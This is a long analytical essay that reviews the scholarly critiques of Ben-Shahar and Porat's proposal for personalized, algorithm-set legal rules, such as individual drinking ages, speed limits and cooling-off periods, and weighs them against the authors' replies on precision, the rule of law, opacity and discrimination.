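# Critiques of Ben-Shahar and Porat's Personalized Law, and the Authors' Replies

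## What Ben-Shahar and Porat propose, and whether precision justifies it

Personalized law means legal rules that vary from person to person according to data about each person. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Ariel Porat, then president of Tel Aviv University, make the fullest case for it in *Personalized Law: Different Rules for Different People* (2021). They propose that governments use algorithms to set a separate speed limit, standard of care, set of consumer rights or scale of fines for each individual. Other legal scholars, some writing before the book appeared, have objected to the aims of such a system, its opacity, the risk of discrimination and the amount of personal data it would give the state.

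### How personal rules differ from existing ones

The law already varies with circumstances. *What Is Personalized Law?*, Ben-Shahar's blog post for an Oxford conference in June 2022, begins with the example of drivers, who all owe more care on a dark, rainy night than on a clear afternoon. A rule can have dozens of such conditions (the weather, the danger of a product, the harm a crime caused) and still be uniform law, which sets the same rule for everyone in the same external circumstances. In the book's chapter *What Is Personalized Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat add differences between people to these conditions. Two drivers on the same wet road could then have different speed limits because one has driven the route safely for years and the other got a license last month.

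Existing law is already partly personalized. In negligence law, which decides when a person must pay for an accident, courts ask how a reasonable person would have acted in the same situation. Casey and Niblett (2019) point out in *Framework for the New Personalization of Law* that if "the same situation" included every relevant fact about the defendant, negligence law would already be fully personal. Judges do not go that far, and they tailor the standard after the accident, when it is too late to guide the defendant. Data and instant communication make it possible to tailor the rule beforehand. Casey and Niblett call the extreme case a micro-directive, a command issued to one person for one set of circumstances. Their example of an early form is the smart traffic light, which uses data on traffic and weather but shows the driver only red or green.

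Ben-Shahar and Porat would replace the "reasonable person" with a "reasonable you", so that a highly skilled doctor would owe patients a higher standard of care. Mayson (2022), in *But What Is Personalized Law?*, finds the concept of personalized law elusive and identifies two changes it would make. Lawmakers would prescribe a social outcome, such as a level of risk, instead of conduct, and they would tell each person more exactly in advance what the rule requires.

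The tailoring can be coarse. Finland already sets some fines as a share of the offender's daily income, which requires only one fact about the person and no machine learning. A system at the other extreme would use vast personal data to give every citizen a separate rule. Looking back in Verfassungsblog's *Personalized Law and Social Media* (2023), Ben-Shahar calls this the "radical limit case" that he and Porat imagined in their book.

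### An alcohol age and a right to withdraw

One of Ben-Shahar and Porat's safety rules would personalize the age at which someone may buy alcohol. They model the procedure on car insurance, where companies train algorithms on customer data to learn which traits are associated with accidents. In the University of Chicago podcast interview *Could Personalizing Laws Make Society More Just*, Ben-Shahar asks which facts about a person predict reckless or abusive behavior and drunken driving. An algorithm would use data on a person's traits, past conduct and social interactions to predict the danger they pose to others, and the state would record the prediction as a safety score. That score would determine the person's purchase age, which might be 18 for one person and 24 for another. A cruder version would assign everyone a high, medium or low age. The same method could set the minimum age for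 driving or flying a plane.

The prediction is hard to check because officials can observe who drove drunk after getting permission to buy alcohol, but not who, among the people they refused, would have been harmless. Casey and Niblett describe this problem for bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. Researchers studying bail could estimate the harm from wrongful refusals only because some judges are more lenient than others. A fully personalized rule might remove that variation, and lawmakers might then have to randomize some decisions so that the algorithm could keep learning.

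Ben-Shahar and Porat's example of a protective rule is the cooling-off law, which lets a buyer cancel a purchase within a set period. Ben-Shahar would give a longer period to people who are poorer, less educated or more prone to errors of judgment. The input is information about the buyer's education, income, experience and buying habits. The prediction has two parts, because the chapter *Personalized Legal Areas* makes consumer protections depend on both their value to the particular consumer and their cost to the firm. The command binds the seller, who must give different customers longer or shorter periods. A wealthy and careful shopper might get fewer days than a uniform law now gives.

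Ben-Shahar and Porat suggested in the book that social media could be a rich source for such predictions. Ben-Shahar wrote in 2023 that this argument may have been "a bit hasty". People click and post on impulse, so their profiles may help predict rash purchases or careless driving, but they reveal little about what someone wants from a mortgage or a will. He presents this as his own second thought and names no critic.

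### The precision benefit and its limits

One argument supports both examples. A single drinking age keeps alcohol from careful nineteen-year-olds and lets reckless thirty-year-olds have it. Lawyers call such a rule over- and under-inclusive because it restricts some people its purpose does not require it to restrict and misses others it should cover. If the lawmaker considers more of the relevant facts, both kinds of error should shrink. Ben-Shahar and Porat call this gain the precision benefit. In the chapter *The Precision Benefit* they compare it to the better fit of custom-made shoes, call the reason for it "almost trivial", and extend it to "Any goals, of any law." They also discuss there the cost of gathering and using the extra information, so their claim is about how well a rule fits its goal and does not imply that personalizing is always worth the cost.

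There is little evidence of how large the gain would be. In the University of Chicago's *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?* (2021), Ben-Shahar weighs privacy against 40,000 traffic deaths a year and supposes that data-driven rules could cut them by 30%, saving 12,000 lives, but no trial supports that percentage. The evidence on bail is better. Ben-Shahar says research by Chicago colleagues persuaded him that, with an algorithm choosing whom to release, fewer people would sit in jail and those released would commit fewer crimes. Casey and Niblett discuss similar research and explain that it works because lawmakers can state the objective, which is to balance the risk of flight or a new crime against the burden of detention, and researchers can measure it. In sentencing, by contrast, someone who wants to deter crime and someone who wants to give offenders what they deserve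 will need different facts about the defendant and will reach different sentences, and data cannot show which aim is right.

In his June 2022 post, Ben-Shahar sets three limits on personalized law, which he attributes to the book. First, he thinks it is poorly suited to public and constitutional law, because an individual's rights in those areas have a social value far above their value to the holder. One person's freedom to criticize a minister, for example, matters to everyone who might hear the criticism. Second, he thinks it is hard to personalize laws that protect reputation, relationships, family life, privacy and mental health, because the necessary information is sensitive and hard to verify, though he adds that uniform laws have blind spots in the same areas. Third, on past injustice, he says lawmakers may treat people more favorably because they have faced greater hardship, but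 must not class anyone as more dangerous merely because of discriminatory policies toward them.

The first of these limits seems to conflict with the claim about any goal of any law, which Ben-Shahar repeats in the same post. One can partly reconcile the two by saying that free speech has a purpose, but suiting the individual speaker is only a small part of it, so more data about the speaker would do little to advance that purpose. Accepting this explanation means conceding that the method works best for goals that lawmakers can pursue one person at a time.

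### Where the criticism appeared

Objections to personalized law are older than the book. Ben-Shahar and Porat helped to organize the University of Chicago Law Review's *Symposium on Personalized Law* in April 2018, which included a panel on the challenges. *Personalization of the Law* (Porat, 2019), a lecture from March of that year, mentions the book as work in progress. *Personalized Privacy* (Birnhack, 2020) criticized an earlier proposal by Porat and Lior Strahilevitz. *Incentive Problems in Personalized Law* (Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, 2021) discussed the journal articles and the Chicago symposium, and *The death of law?* (Endicott and Yeung, 2021) discussed personalized norms and the rule of law. The University of Chicago Law Review Online published essays on the book itself in 2022. A conference at Oxford in June 2022 had one panel on the book, and the conference proceedings became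 a series of blog posts (Oxford Law Faculty, *Personalised Law / Law by Algorithm*, 2022). The Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies returned to the subject in June 2024, in an issue that included *The Problem of Measurability in Personalized Law* (Leibovitch, 2024), *Unstable Personalized Law* (Gillis, 2024), *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024), and Ben-Shahar and Porat's own *Personalized Law and the Problem of Misinformation* (2024). Because the book came before the criticisms of 2022 and 2024, it can anticipate them but not reply to them.

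### Precision in the service of what?

Personalized law can serve any purpose, so a government must still choose which purposes to pursue. In *Why Personalized Law?* (2022), Horst Eidenmueller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, objects that precision is not a goal in itself and that Ben-Shahar and Porat have avoided the question of what their project is for. He thinks its natural justification is the utilitarian one of maximizing social welfare. Personalized law and utilitarianism both rest on normative individualism, roughly the view that what counts in the end is how things go for individuals. Since Eidenmueller regards utilitarianism as a highly problematic social philosophy, he would give personalized law only a limited role.

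Much in the authors' own examples bears him out. In their chapter on particular legal areas, standards of care vary in order to reduce the costs of accidents, consumer protections go where their value justifies their price, and criminal sanctions depend on what it takes to deter. Those are the goals of welfare economics. The limit on constitutional rights points the same way, since it exempts rights whose worth goes beyond their value to the holder. (Eidenmueller nonetheless lists voting rights among the things that the authors think lawmakers could personalize.)

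Still, personalized law can serve goals other than welfare. Ben-Shahar suggests that punitive laws could use individual circumstances to assess how culpable an offender is, and someone who believes in punishment according to desert has more reason to want that than a utilitarian has. Fines tied to income serve fairness by equalizing the burden on rich and poor. Eidenmueller seems right that the goal of precision has to come from somewhere else, but his further claim that this goal is naturally welfare is weaker.

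Eidenmueller also warns about where the project leads. In a January 2022 summary for an Oxford blog, he expects welfare maximization "turbocharged by technology and administered by the state" to end in a totalitarian dystopia if governments pursue it radically and without compromise. He thinks they should concentrate on controlling the "wild" personalization that powerful companies practice. The condition matters because Porat had already said in 2021 that any implementation must go step by step, in areas where the data about differences between people are especially reliable and relevant. Porat's position limits where personalization starts and how fast it proceeds, but leaves open how far it should eventually go.

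Ben-Shahar came closer to the point in the University of Chicago (2022) podcast, released on February 2, when the host asked about the most common criticisms. Speaking of China's social credit system, he faulted its goals, above all obedience to the Communist Party, rather than its method. He said he would like guarantees that a personalized system would serve the goals that liberal democracies cherish. He was speaking generally about data in government hands and did not mention Eidenmueller. He also granted that matters in China got worse once the system became personalized. If personalization serves bad goals more effectively as well as good ones, the case for it depends almost entirely on those guarantees, which precision does not provide.

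### Stating the goal in advance

Even a legislature with admirable goals has to state them in a form that an algorithm can use, which was Casey and Niblett's main theme two years before the book came out. A legislature can post a limit of 55 miles per hour without deciding whether the point is to prevent accidents, save fuel or reduce pollution, but a designer of personal speed limits must decide beforehand how to weigh travel time, safety, fuel and clean air against one another. An algorithm told only to minimize accidents would set every limit at zero. Similarly, an algorithm that set drinking ages only to prevent drunk driving would never let anyone drink. Casey and Niblett are sympathetic to personalization, but they expect disagreement about the purposes of laws to obstruct it more than a lack of data or technology.

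They consider avoiding the need to state an objective by having an algorithm learn from past judgments and predict what judges would have decided. But such a system would repeat any systematic bias in the case law and work poorly in areas where the law's purpose shifts. If it replaced judges, it would also end the new judicial decisions through which the law develops. And it would make decisions more consistent but no more personalized.

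Casey and Niblett hold that lawmakers must settle their goals in advance, but Gregory Klass of Georgetown University doubts that they can (*Tailoring ex Machina*, 2022). On his reading of the proposal, legislators would specify a law's goals and the relative weight of each, then hand the work to computer scientists, data managers and statisticians. Klass objects that successful lawmaking does not proceed in that order, because people revise, supplement and sometimes abandon their aims while they work out how to achieve them. Suppose a legislature gives great weight to road safety and then learns that its model bars some citizens from buying alcohol until they are forty. Some members may then realize that they also care about treating adults as adults, which nobody had listed as a goal.

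A defender of Ben-Shahar and Porat could answer that legislators can inspect the results, change the weights and run the model again, and that today's statutes also stay as they are until someone amends them. The 2021 University of Chicago article on the book describes much discussion of each law's goals during the design of the algorithm. The defender's answer is a good reply to Klass's description of a single handover from legislators to technicians, but it is weaker once the output consists of millions of separate commands. Any legislator can see roughly what a drinking age of 21 does, but with a million individual ages, legislators would depend on the technicians' summaries to know what they had enacted. Klass raises a related worry that misconduct in the legislative process would become harder to detect.

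He also doubts that one argument can cover every law, because he thinks the case for personalizing depends on the type of rule (a duty, a power, a privilege) and the type of trait (an ability, a propensity, a preference). The right to withdraw from a contract is a legal power, which the buyer can choose to use, and tailoring it to the buyer's capacities helps the buyer. A speed limit is a duty, and personalizing it would place a heavier burden on a driver with a bad record for the sake of other people. Ben-Shahar and Porat's proposal for inheritance is milder than either. The state would use wealth, education, years of marriage and number of children to predict how a person would want to divide an estate, and would apply the prediction only if that person left no will. A mistaken prediction is easy to correct, since anyone can override it by writing a will, whereas a mistaken legal age for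 alcohol binds the person regardless. Better fit may be a benefit in all of these cases, but it does not justify them equally.

### Better than the rules in force

In *Moving Toward Personalized Law*, Cary Coglianese (2022) of the University of Pennsylvania sets a lower standard, arguing that personalized law need only be better than the imperfect rules in place today. He agrees with Ben-Shahar and Porat that rules generalize to spare officials the work of deciding each case, and that these generalizations sometimes produce the wrong result. Among the hurdles for personalized law, he singles out completeness (leaving nothing out), consensus (reaching agreement) and currency (staying up to date). He offers custom and competence as partial solutions that could win public acceptance, though he does not expect them to prevent every problem or think they have to.

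Coglianese's standard is fair to Ben-Shahar and Porat because it compares an algorithm with a real speed limit, not an ideal one. Casey and Niblett recommend a similar comparison and add the human judge as another alternative. But deciding which alternative is better requires a measure. Most people would accept the same measure for road deaths or for crimes by people on bail, so a legislature could learn from a careful trial whether to switch. No trial could settle that for sentencing while legislators disagree about whether punishment should deter or give offenders their due. Agreement on goals is therefore a precondition for applying Coglianese's standard, not just one of several obstacles to meeting it.

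Ben-Shahar and Porat's claim is strongest, then, for laws whose goals people can agree on, state beforehand and measure for each person. Ben-Shahar's June 2022 post appeared after Eidenmueller's and Coglianese's essays, but it mentions neither and still refers to any goal of any law. In his May 2023 Verfassungsblog essay, he claims only that personalization could better achieve "many goals of many laws". He doesn't explain the narrower wording.

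## Whether personalized commands are still law: generality, reasons and opacity

In *The death of law?*, Timothy Endicott, a law professor at Oxford, and Karen Yeung, who works on law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham, argue that a society run by commands to individuals would have replaced law with "technological management." Their objection would apply even if a legislature agreed on its goals and could measure them. The article dates from 2021, the same year as *Personalized Law*, but it responds to earlier articles rather than to the book. These include a 2014 paper by Porat and Strahilevitz on default rules, Ben-Shahar and Porat's 2016 article on negligence, and Casey and Niblett's work on micro-directives. Endicott and Yeung assume for the sake of argument that the predictions would be accurate, so evidence that algorithms predict well does not answer their objection. They also set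 aside bias, privacy and inscrutability as "collateral" problems.

### From general rules to responsibility

They begin by claiming that law orders a community through general rules, which apply to classes of people, and through legal powers, such as the power to make a contract. Porat and Strahilevitz had themselves described law as impersonal, but they saw this as a defect that data could fix.

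Endicott and Yeung value general rules because they work against arbitrary government, which they define as government that acts without responding to the reasons that ought to guide it. An official who applies a general rule can point to it to show that the decision was more than a whim. They admit that general rules are also arbitrary in their own way. A uniform blood-alcohol limit stops some people who are fit to drive and lets others drive impaired. A ban on driving when "unduly dangerous" would match its purpose perfectly in principle, but it would leave drivers subject to the judgment of whichever officer applied it. Personalization is attractive because it seems to avoid this choice by giving each driver a command that is both exact and well fitted.

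Endicott and Yeung then set out two principles. Under the principle of private agency, the state must treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves and give them legal powers over certain crucial parts of their lives. Under the principle of public agency, officials and institutions must make certain crucial decisions for reasons that they can show to the community. People may marry or leave a legacy for foolish reasons, and the state should not check those reasons, whereas a public body holds its powers only in order to use them responsibly.

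The last premise is that unrestrained machine-generated commands would violate both principles. People would become objects for the state to assess or gratify, and the state's only real act would be to order everyone to obey the machine's output. The conclusion is narrower than the article's title. Endicott and Yeung oppose "indiscriminate" personalization, and say they cannot list all the crucial decisions that people or officials must make for themselves. They offer clear cases instead, so much of their argument depends on how convincing those cases are.

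### Wills, votes and traffic lights

Porat and Strahilevitz proposed asking a sample of people how they would leave their property and studying their data profiles. When someone died without a will, the state would divide the estate according to the answers of people with similar profiles. The division would match the wishes of the dead more closely, and many people could save the cost of a will.

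Endicott and Yeung reply that this mistakes the purpose of inheritance law. A will is an act by which someone disposes of property, and the state gives effect to that act rather than treating the will as evidence of a preference to be satisfied. Where there is no will, lawmakers can pursue aims other than the owner's wishes, such as providing for children or keeping a family housed. Endicott and Yeung also argue that if good predictions justify dividing an estate, they would equally justify letting a machine make living people's gifts, pay their debts and choose their investments. An uncle who received a present from such a system could not thank his niece for it, since she would have done nothing. They think property ownership itself would disappear, and they present marriage by algorithm as the absurd conclusion of the same reasoning.

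This objection is convincing about marriage but less so about the original proposal. Someone who dies without a will under today's rules has not used the power to make one either, and Porat and Strahilevitz would leave that power intact. In the University of Chicago podcast, Ben-Shahar imagines a website, "inheritance.gov", where people could look up their current default and see how it changes when they have another child. Endicott and Yeung do not object to software that drafts a will for its owner to sign, revise or ignore. Unlike such a draft, a personalized default takes effect if the owner does nothing, but so do the existing rules for people who die without a will. The objection still shows that inheritance law may have purposes other than satisfying the wishes of the dead. That is a good reason to doubt this goal, but it does not show that a personalized default would fail to be law.

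The voting age is a better example for Endicott and Yeung. The state could estimate each adolescent's intellectual and emotional maturity and grant the vote accordingly, which would fit the purpose of a minimum age more closely than going by birthdays does. Endicott and Yeung think the result would be more arbitrary, because a community ought not to rank its members' judgment when it distributes political power, and it expresses its refusal to do so by setting a single voting age.

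Ben-Shahar and Porat would also keep the vote uniform. In *Law is Impersonal*, a post for the June 2022 Oxford conference, Endicott quotes their warning against personalizing rights where "equal participation by people is critical for a democracy". Ben-Shahar and Porat do imagine a personalized constitution that covers even voting rights, as Eidenmueller noted, but only as a thought experiment. The exception for voting was in the book before its critics wrote about it, and it fully meets the voting objection. Endicott thinks this exception supports a "conclusive refutation" of personalizing everything as a general strategy. It does refute the claim about any goal of any law. But Ben-Shahar and Porat also say their basic question is the right scope of personalized law, and a method can have important exceptions and still be widely useful.

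Endicott and Yeung do not extend their argument about voting to driving licenses. They accept that a machine could replace the driving examiner, since a license already depends on the applicant's own ability. They would also allow an algorithm to judge moment by moment, from how someone drives, whether they are too impaired to continue. A personalized age for buying alcohol lies between a license and a vote, because it concerns danger, as a license does, but reaching the age is also a public sign of adulthood. One point in its favor, which Endicott and Yeung credit to the philosopher Joseph Raz, is that tailored restrictions could increase freedom where a general ban used to be the only way to achieve a good public purpose. For example, a careful nineteen-year-old who cannot buy beer under a general ban might be allowed to.

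Endicott and Yeung's example of harmless algorithmic control is a traffic light that gives the busier direction more time. A police officer could do the same by hand, and nobody needs a reasoned public decision about which lane has a green light at a given moment. Casey and Niblett had used the smart traffic light as an early form of micro-directive, so the two sides agree on this example, but the agreement is limited because a traffic light shows the same color to everyone approaching from the same direction. Endicott and Yeung concede more to personalization by accepting the driving test, in which a machine assesses one applicant's own driving.

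### A parking fine and a tax bill

In his 2022 post on the book, Endicott says that Ben-Shahar and Porat advocate two different things. One is radical personalization, which replaces general rules with individual commands. He identifies this with their slogan "to each their own law". The other is writing a larger number of general rules that better fit the relevant considerations. Endicott favors this second approach and thinks it is often obvious good sense.

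Endicott illustrates the better kind of general rule with a scene from the book's introduction. David, a fictional driver, gets a $97 parking ticket, though an acquaintance paid $39 in the same neighborhood. The fines differ because drivers with higher incomes pay 2.5 times the basic amount (strictly, $97.50). Endicott points out that one general rule produces both fines. David could look up the basic fine and the income bands, check the calculation, and complain to his representative that the multiplier is too high.

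Income tax already works this way, with its progressive rates, allowances and reliefs. Endicott contrasts it with a tax that really would give everyone their own law. The state would abolish the schedule of rates and use each person's spending and financial behavior to estimate how much they could afford to pay. Giving human collectors that discretion would subject taxpayers to arbitrary government, even if every collector were honest. A computer with honest programmers could remove the corruption, but the only rationale for the bill would still be the "unregulated say-so of the machine".

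Hellgardt (2026), in *Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law*, similarly distinguishes Ben-Shahar's individual rules from "granular law", in which lawmakers divide broad legal categories into finer and finer ones.

The distinction is harder to maintain than either of them suggests. An algorithm that sets taxes also applies one formula to everybody, so two people with identical data would get identical bills. Drawing on the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, Mayson argues that all rules must generalize in some way, and classifies the forms this can take. Ben-Shahar wrote in June 2022 that under personalized law each person is "a pool of one, the recipient of their own singular rule". On Mayson's view, no rule can be quite that singular. A model that sets a speed limit for one driver has to rely on what happened to other drivers with similar records, so it still sorts people into classes,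 although the classes are small and very numerous.

So even radical personalization keeps generality in a thin sense, but Endicott's taxpayer can no longer trace the bill to provisions that somebody enacted for a reason. An affordability tax with a dozen published factors and weights might set a different amount for nearly everyone, but it would be closer to David's parking fine than to the mysterious tax bill.

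The two changes that Mayson identifies, toward prescribing outcomes and toward spelling out each person's duty in advance, could obscure the reasons for a command. Suppose a legislature enacts a maximum acceptable risk of a serious accident, and a driver's dashboard then shows a personal speed limit of 52 miles per hour. That instruction is clearer than "drive with reasonable care", and Endicott and Yeung grant that such guidance would be a real benefit. But today lawmakers or officials set the limit on a road sign. Under the new system, nobody in government would have chosen 52, and only the model would connect that number to the legislature's decision about risk.

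### What uniform rules are for

Ben-Shahar and Porat often defend personalization by comparing law with medicine. In their 2016 article, they wrote that personalized safety standards could reduce the cost of accidents just as personalized medicine saves lives. They repeat the comparison in the book, and in his June 2022 post Ben-Shahar asks why law should not be personalized if medicine, education and parenting all work better that way. Endicott quotes this question and answers that law "does not treat, teach, or nurture". A doctor succeeds if the patient in front of her recovers, so a standard dose is only a way to save money or effort. Law has to order a whole community, and sometimes its purpose is uniformity, as when everyone must drive on the same side of the road. Ben-Shahar and Porat themselves write in the book that it would be a "disaster" to let some people drive on the left.

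The comparison with medicine works well for laws meant to help the person they apply to. Ben-Shahar complains in the University of Chicago podcast that every patient gets the same drug leaflet, with 10,000 words in tiny type, and throws it away. A leaflet that listed only the risks relevant to one patient would be better for much the same reason as a fitted dose. (Medicine and law are not perfect opposites, because uniform health care can be a form of solidarity, as Endicott and Yeung concede in a footnote.) The comparison works badly for rules about how people deal with one another. Hellgardt observes that such rules settle conflicts between at least two parties, so lawmakers cannot fit them to the needs of only one. For instance, two people who sign a contract need the same default terms to fill its gaps.

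Hellgardt also thinks that people use shared rules to judge what others are doing. If every driver on a motorway had a personal speed limit, nobody could tell whether the driver behind was breaking the law. Ben-Shahar and Porat partly anticipate this problem in their chapter on data, where they argue that people may often find it easier to know their personal command than to work out what a uniform rule requires. That could well be true if the command appears on a dashboard, but it wouldn't help drivers know what the law requires of others, which is Hellgardt's concern.

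Mayson suggests that personalized law could also deprive people of the communal experience of complying with shared rules. The book does not address this loss at length, and it is hard to say how much it matters. Few drivers feel much fellowship in obeying the same speed limit, but people may accept an irritating rule more easily when they can see their neighbors following it too.

*The Political Economy of Personalized Law* argues that uniform rules make injustice easier to detect and can protect minorities, and that personalization weakens the social enforcement of rights and undercuts legal activism. Suppose a shop tells a customer she has seven days to return a purchase. If the law gives every buyer fourteen, a friend or a consumer group can tell her that the shop is wrong. If the period differs for every buyer, the friend can't tell from her own experience how long the customer has,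 and the customer has to check with whoever runs the algorithm.

### Explanations and reasons

Anyone who wants to check the government faces the same difficulty. Klass argues that lawmakers threaten the rule of law if they issue individual commands without explaining why they treat people differently. He also worries that lawmakers could hide misconduct. A favor to one group usually has to appear in the text of an ordinary statute, where opponents can find it, but in a personalized system it could lie in the choice of training data or the weight of one factor among hundreds. Ben-Shahar himself asks whether governments could "stealthily advance perverse policies" through less transparent commands, and he says that the book examines this danger.

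The book already contained several answers to this. In the concluding chapter, Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that legislators would make their bargains more transparent if they had to state specific goals and priorities for each law, and that humans would still choose the data and look for undesirable patterns to repair. In the chapter on distributive justice, they call their approach "transparent statistical methods". Ben-Shahar added in the University of Chicago podcast in February 2022 that bias is very hard to prove when a police officer stops some drivers and lets others go, but that with an algorithm one can see which factors led to the treatment and change the offending line of code. He was answering a general question about unfair treatment and did not mention Klass.

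These answers largely address Klass's worry about misconduct, if the state publishes the goals, the factors and their weights. An auditor can test a published model on thousands of invented citizens, which nobody can do with a police officer. It is less clear whether Ben-Shahar and Porat could accept full publication, because they also regard the large number of characteristics and commands as a restraint on gaming, in which people change their behavior or data to get a more favorable personal rule.

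Even complete transparency would not satisfy Endicott and Yeung, who distinguish an explanation of a machine's output from a reason for a decision. They imagine an overloaded senior tribunal that could pass its simple cases either to a panel of newly qualified solicitors or to a system that predicts from past rulings what the tribunal would decide. They prefer the solicitors, even if the system predicts perfectly and the solicitors sometimes make mistakes, because the solicitors would hear arguments and weigh them under the law, and so could give reasons for their decision and answer for it. Engineers can inspect a simple model such as a decision tree directly, and other techniques can partly explain deep neural networks, which are otherwise largely uninterpretable. But these methods show how the inputs led to the output, not why the losing party ought to lose.

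Whether an explanation of a personalized rule also supplies a reason for it probably depends on the factor used. Ben-Shahar suggests that a driver's speed limit could reflect how well the driver slept, according to a fitness tracker. If the limit drops after a bad night, the state can give a good reason, which is that tired people react slowly and the legislature has decided how much risk to allow. Suppose instead that the limit drops because the driver shops online after midnight and the model links that habit to more accidents. An engineer could explain this result just as exactly, but the driver could fairly ask what shopping has to do with driving. A legislature could meet much of the objection by allowing only factors with an intelligible connection to the harm, but it would lose some predictive accuracy and with it part of the precision benefit.

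Ben-Shahar's other defense is that human judges are no better. In his June 2022 post he grants that only a human judge can look a defendant in the eye, but says that implicit bias, politics and cognitive limits often spoil the judge's conclusions. The book's last chapter had already compared judges who "see" people with algorithms that "scan" them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that judges are more accurate or less prejudiced, and it fits the comparative standard that Coglianese recommends. It does not answer Endicott and Yeung, who agree that human tribunals are sometimes capricious but accept this because litigants get a hearing, reasons and an appeal, and because somebody is responsible for the result. Ben-Shahar's complaint that uniform rules ignore relevant differences between people fails to answer them for a similar reason. It is a good argument against a poll tax, but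 Endicott rejects the poll tax too and would replace it with a better general rule.

One of Ben-Shahar's suggestions comes close to meeting the demand for public agency. In the podcast he describes an arrangement for bail in which an algorithm recommends a decision and a judge makes the final one, but can override the algorithm only by giving good reasons. Endicott and Yeung allow in a footnote that a machine tribunal might be compatible with the rule of law if litigants could appeal. But the judge in Ben-Shahar's arrangement has to justify only a departure from the algorithm, so a judge who followed its advice to keep someone in jail would not owe the defendant any reasons.

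## Equal treatment, discrimination and unstable predictions

Personal rules could be unequal even if officials gave full reasons for each one, and critics mean different things by "unequal". Some object to treating people differently at all. Mayson warns of disparate impact, where a rule affects a protected group worse than others without mentioning that group. Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, is concerned about arbitrary differences, as when a person's rule changes because somebody retrained the model.

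### Equal treatment of unequal people

Ben-Shahar answers the general objection by arguing that uniform treatment can itself be unjust. In his June 2022 post, he quotes US Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter's statement that "there is no greater inequality than the equal treatment of unequals". He and Porat had already made the argument in the book's seventh chapter, *Personalization and Distributive Justice*, where they hold that if desert and need depend on a person's attributes, a just system should treat people differently in proportion to those attributes.

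Few people would dispute this principle, but it is hard to decide which differences are relevant. Income is relevant to a fine because the fine is supposed to hurt. It is less obvious that a buyer's education should affect her right to return a coat. Data might show that less educated buyers regret more purchases, but not whether they are therefore entitled to more time than other buyers to return them.

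In consumer law, the two sides also disagree about who gains from uniform rules. Ben-Shahar says in University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022) that when everyone has the same protections, educated and affluent people enjoy them disproportionately. Hellgardt thinks careful buyers subsidize vulnerable ones. Careful buyers accept rules they do not need, and because all buyers have the same rights, sellers offer them all average prices and conditions. If the law exempted careful buyers from these rules, vulnerable buyers would pay for their own protection through higher prices or weaker contracts, which Hellgardt calls a "redistribution from the bottom up". Which account is correct may depend on the right in question. If affluent shoppers make most of the returns, a uniform right to withdraw makes poorer customers bear part of the cost. If the people who most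 need the right also use it most, Hellgardt is correct. A regulator could find out who returns which goods before personalizing the right.

Hellgardt also expects stigma. A 25-year-old who still cannot buy alcohol, or who needs a parent's consent for every contract, may feel publicly degraded and become isolated. Ben-Shahar conceded in his 2023 essay on social media that this kind of stigma is "very possible". In the University of Chicago podcast, he had hoped that people would be treated more harshly in some areas and better in others, with higher standards of care but more consumer protections. That might even out the burdens, but it may not make up for the stigma of being labeled both dangerous and gullible by the state.

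### How many people are in a pool of one

Ben-Shahar's other defense is that personalized law does not treat people as members of groups. American courts require a government to have unusually strong reasons for classifying people by race, and somewhat less strong reasons for classifying them by sex. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, even though police arrested young men for drunk driving more often than young women. In the book's eighth chapter, *Personalized Law and Equal Protection*, Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that weighing many attributes eases the constitutional problem because it does not single out the members of a class for the same treatment. Sex might be one small factor in setting each person's minimum purchase age, so a careful man could be allowed to buy beer at a younger age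 than a reckless woman.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the law lumps all men together, but a poor one to a man who must wait four months longer than his sister to buy beer, even though they have the same habits and driving record. He waits longer only because of his sex, and giving sex a small weight shortens the extra wait without changing the reason for it.

The claim that each person is "a pool of one" has a similar weakness. A model has a fixed list of inputs, and two people who match on all of them get the same rule, however different they are in other ways. Twenty yes-or-no inputs give just over a million possible profiles, so a country with 200 million drivers would average about 190 drivers per profile. Thirty inputs give more than a billion profiles, and if the traits were spread evenly, most drivers would have a profile to themselves. But the model would then have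 to estimate their risk from people who differ from them on at least one input.

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, discuss people whom a model fits badly. In one example, a computer science department admits graduate students only by undergraduate major and grades. It may reject a capable applicant who majored in something else and then worked in the field, because the model ignores work experience. Adding that input would help this applicant, but there will always be others whose circumstances nobody thought to record. Cen and Raghavan therefore propose that when a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception, and inflict the harm only if sufficiently confident that the presumption is wrong. The state could not meet this standard just by showing that its model uses many factors. Because the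 standard depends on how serious the harm could be, it would matter far more for bail than for a drug leaflet.

### Equal risk, unequal speed limits

Mayson thinks that rules that use big data to target social outcomes are likely to have a disparate racial impact. A rule about conduct, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, restricts everyone in the same way, while a rule that caps accident risk most heavily restricts the people whom the data associate with accidents. If race has influenced where people live, what they earn or how closely the police watch them, it has also influenced the data, and the restrictions will tend to differ by race.

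An invented example shows how this could happen to two drivers who pose the same danger. Each speeds on a hundred trips a year. Police catch one speeding trip in a hundred in the first driver's neighborhood and one in twenty in the second's, so the first driver can expect one ticket and the second five. A model with no information about race starts from 60 miles per hour and subtracts two for every ticket, which gives the first driver a limit of 58 and the second a limit of 50. If the first neighborhood is mostly white and the second mostly Black, the difference in policing creates a racial gap in speed limits. The gap can also widen, because at 55 miles per hour only the second driver is speeding, and another ticket will lower that driver's limit again.

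Better data would repair this case. Lawmakers could train the model on crashes, which happen whether or not an officer is watching. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, make a similar choice in their study of the software that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help predict reoffending. They count people as reoffenders only if a new sentence actually sends them back to prison. They reject re-arrest as a measure because arrest rates often differ between groups, and a model that learns from them can reinforce the bias. (Most convictions begin with an arrest, so this reduces the problem without removing it.)

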